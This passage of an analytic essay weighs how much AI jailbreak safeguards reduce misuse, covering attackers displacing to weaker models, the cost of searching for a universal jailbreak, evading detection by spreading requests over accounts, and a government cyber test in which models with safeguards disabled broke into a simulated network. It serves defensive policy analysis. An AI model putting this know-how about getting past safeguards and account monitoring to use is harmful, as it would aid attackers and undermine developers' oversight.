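*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that attackers will probably try several other models if one refuses them. Some will give up or get caught, but the rest may find a model that is easy to break. This is called displacement, and it can cancel most of what a single company achieves.

In the worked case, better safeguards stop 370 people who would have got through before. If a share m of them move to a model that still costs $58 to jailbreak, and that model gives them a fraction r of the uplift the stronger model would have given, the share of the gain lost is m × r.

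| Share who move (m) | Relative uplift of the weaker model (r) | Remaining harm | Reduction from $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | $0.30 million | 92.5% |
| 50% | 60% | $1.41 million | 65% |
| 100% | 60% | $2.52 million | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | $4.00 million | 0% |

If half of them move and the weaker model is 60% as useful, the safeguards lose 30% of their benefit. If everyone moves to an equally useful model, the safeguards lose all of their benefit. The company that improved its safeguards would see misuse of its own service fall by 92.5% in every row, so it couldn't tell from its own records how much harm had moved elsewhere.

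Attackers who are blocked by one model can switch to another, which is a good reason to improve the weakest safeguards first. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with existing defences, so the companies that are behind could adopt those defences. Governments could require a minimum standard of protection when they buy AI services. Attackers will still be able to use open-weight models, but they will give up some capability by doing so as long as the best closed models are more capable.

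### What else does the work achieve?

A search that needs many attempts also takes time and attracts attention. According to FAR.AI's figures, a random search for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 would require testing an average of at least 333 combinations with eight requests each, or more than 2,600 harmful requests. A company that monitors its accounts has a good chance of noticing so many requests, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

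Even a safeguard that delays misuse by only a few months is valuable if defenders use that time to repair their systems. Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws in Firefox with a model that most people couldn't use. If criminals had obtained an equally capable model on the same day, they could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them.

Safety training also protects users who mean no harm, such as someone who asks whether to mix two cleaning products, or someone in distress who asks about a dangerous dose of medicine. These users aren't trying to get around the safeguards, so this benefit doesn't depend on how well the training resists jailbreaks.

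### What do legitimate users lose?

Safeguards also block harmless requests, and the calculation should include that cost. If half of the misusers they stop move to a weaker model, the safeguards prevent $2.59 million of harm. If they also block 500,000 harmless requests, they do more good than harm only if those blocks cost users less than $5.18 each on average.

Most blocked requests probably do less harm than that, because the user can reword the question or get an answer from an older model. But some do far more, such as when a security team can't get help reproducing a flaw and may leave it open for longer, which helps attackers. These cases don't show up in an average, so it makes sense for developers to give vetted professionals less restricted access.

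A drawback of vetting is that it limits the best tools to a few approved users. Large companies can prove who they are and often already have contracts with the developer. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a researcher in a country the developer doesn't serve, may have neither advantage. Approved companies can also get ahead of competitors who are still waiting. Whoever controls the list of approved users has considerable power. For example, when the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 in June 2026, some US organisations got it back before everyone else.

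These are reasons to design vetting better. Developers could publish their criteria, let people appeal, and offer free access to maintainers of important open-source software. They could also set a date for reviewing each restriction, so that a temporary precaution doesn't give vetted users a lasting advantage.

### Do a few experts do most of the damage?

The worked case assumes that everyone who succeeds in misusing the system does the same damage. If the five people with the largest budgets each did 100 times as much damage as anyone else, better safeguards without displacement would reduce expected harm only from $8.95 million to $5.25 million, or by 41%, because all five would still get past them.

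But experts may need the model less. If it raises their chance of success by only a tenth as much as it raises other people's, the harm falls by 83%, from $4.45 million to $0.75 million. The answer therefore depends on whether AI mainly turns beginners into competent attackers or makes competent attackers faster. The hacking cases that Anthropic reported in 2026 include both. No affordable safeguard on a commercial model is likely to stop a well-funded state, which can build its own models or download one.

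### How does rising ability change the sum?

Higher uplift multiplies both the harm that safeguards prevent and the harm they don't prevent. If uplift in the original case rose from one percentage point to ten, better safeguards would prevent $37 million of harm instead of $3.7 million. But the 30 people who still got through would cause $3 million of harm, up from $300,000.

Better safeguards cut the number of people who get through from 400 to 30, a factor of about 13. If a developer took this as permission to release a model with 20 times the uplift, the world would be worse off than before. False confidence is therefore dangerous, and a good result on a jailbreak test can't justify a release by itself.

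Uplift can rise suddenly. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes having models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

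| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested ideas and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

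The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what an attacker might gain after getting past them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network, so a real company with an alert security team should be harder to break into. Still, the change from no successes to success in every completed run is large, and OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its scale for cyber capability.

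The low running cost makes safeguards more important. If a jailbreak for such a model cost $58, a first attack at the median price would cost $226 in total. If the jailbreak cost $14,200, the same attack would cost $14,368, nearly all of it for the jailbreak. Displacement would also be less of a problem at first because, judging by this test, a person who switched to GPT-5.6 Sol would make no progress. That advantage lasts only until other companies release equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

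*Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the web security service Let's Encrypt, says nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall. In July, a researcher quoted in Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) thought AI was so far helping people study flaws more than exploit them. By October, Google had reported that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, according to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). The increase may not be due to AI, but it gives defenders less reason to relax.

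### What restricted release and outside defences add

Safety training and classifiers mainly reduce s, the share of people who get through. Restricted release reduces N by keeping most would-be misusers away from the model. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to organisations such as Mozilla is a clear example. An attacker then has to steal an approved user's access or deceive the people who grant it, which is usually harder than writing another prompt.

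Restricting a model's release mostly gives defenders more time, since competitors and open-weight developers tend to catch up. That time is useful only if defenders can fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. The Linux security team has had to add maintainers just to handle the flaw reports. A developer that withholds a model for six months could therefore do more good by also paying people to write and check fixes.

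Defences outside the model reduce u and D. Firefox runs each website in a separate compartment, so an attacker usually has to combine two flaws to take control of the computer. Automatic updates shorten the time a known flaw is useful, backups make ransom demands less effective, and a security team can interrupt an attack that a model has begun. These examples support Rescorla's advice to invest more in patching and recovery, even if he was too pessimistic about finding flaws.

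Because the terms in the formula multiply, modest improvements to several of them can greatly reduce expected harm. Halving any three cuts it to an eighth. Outside defences are especially valuable because they also work against people who use open-weight models and experts able to carry out any jailbreak. In the worked case with partial displacement, halving the damage from each successful attack would cut the remaining harm from $1.41 million to about $0.7 million, whichever model the attackers used.
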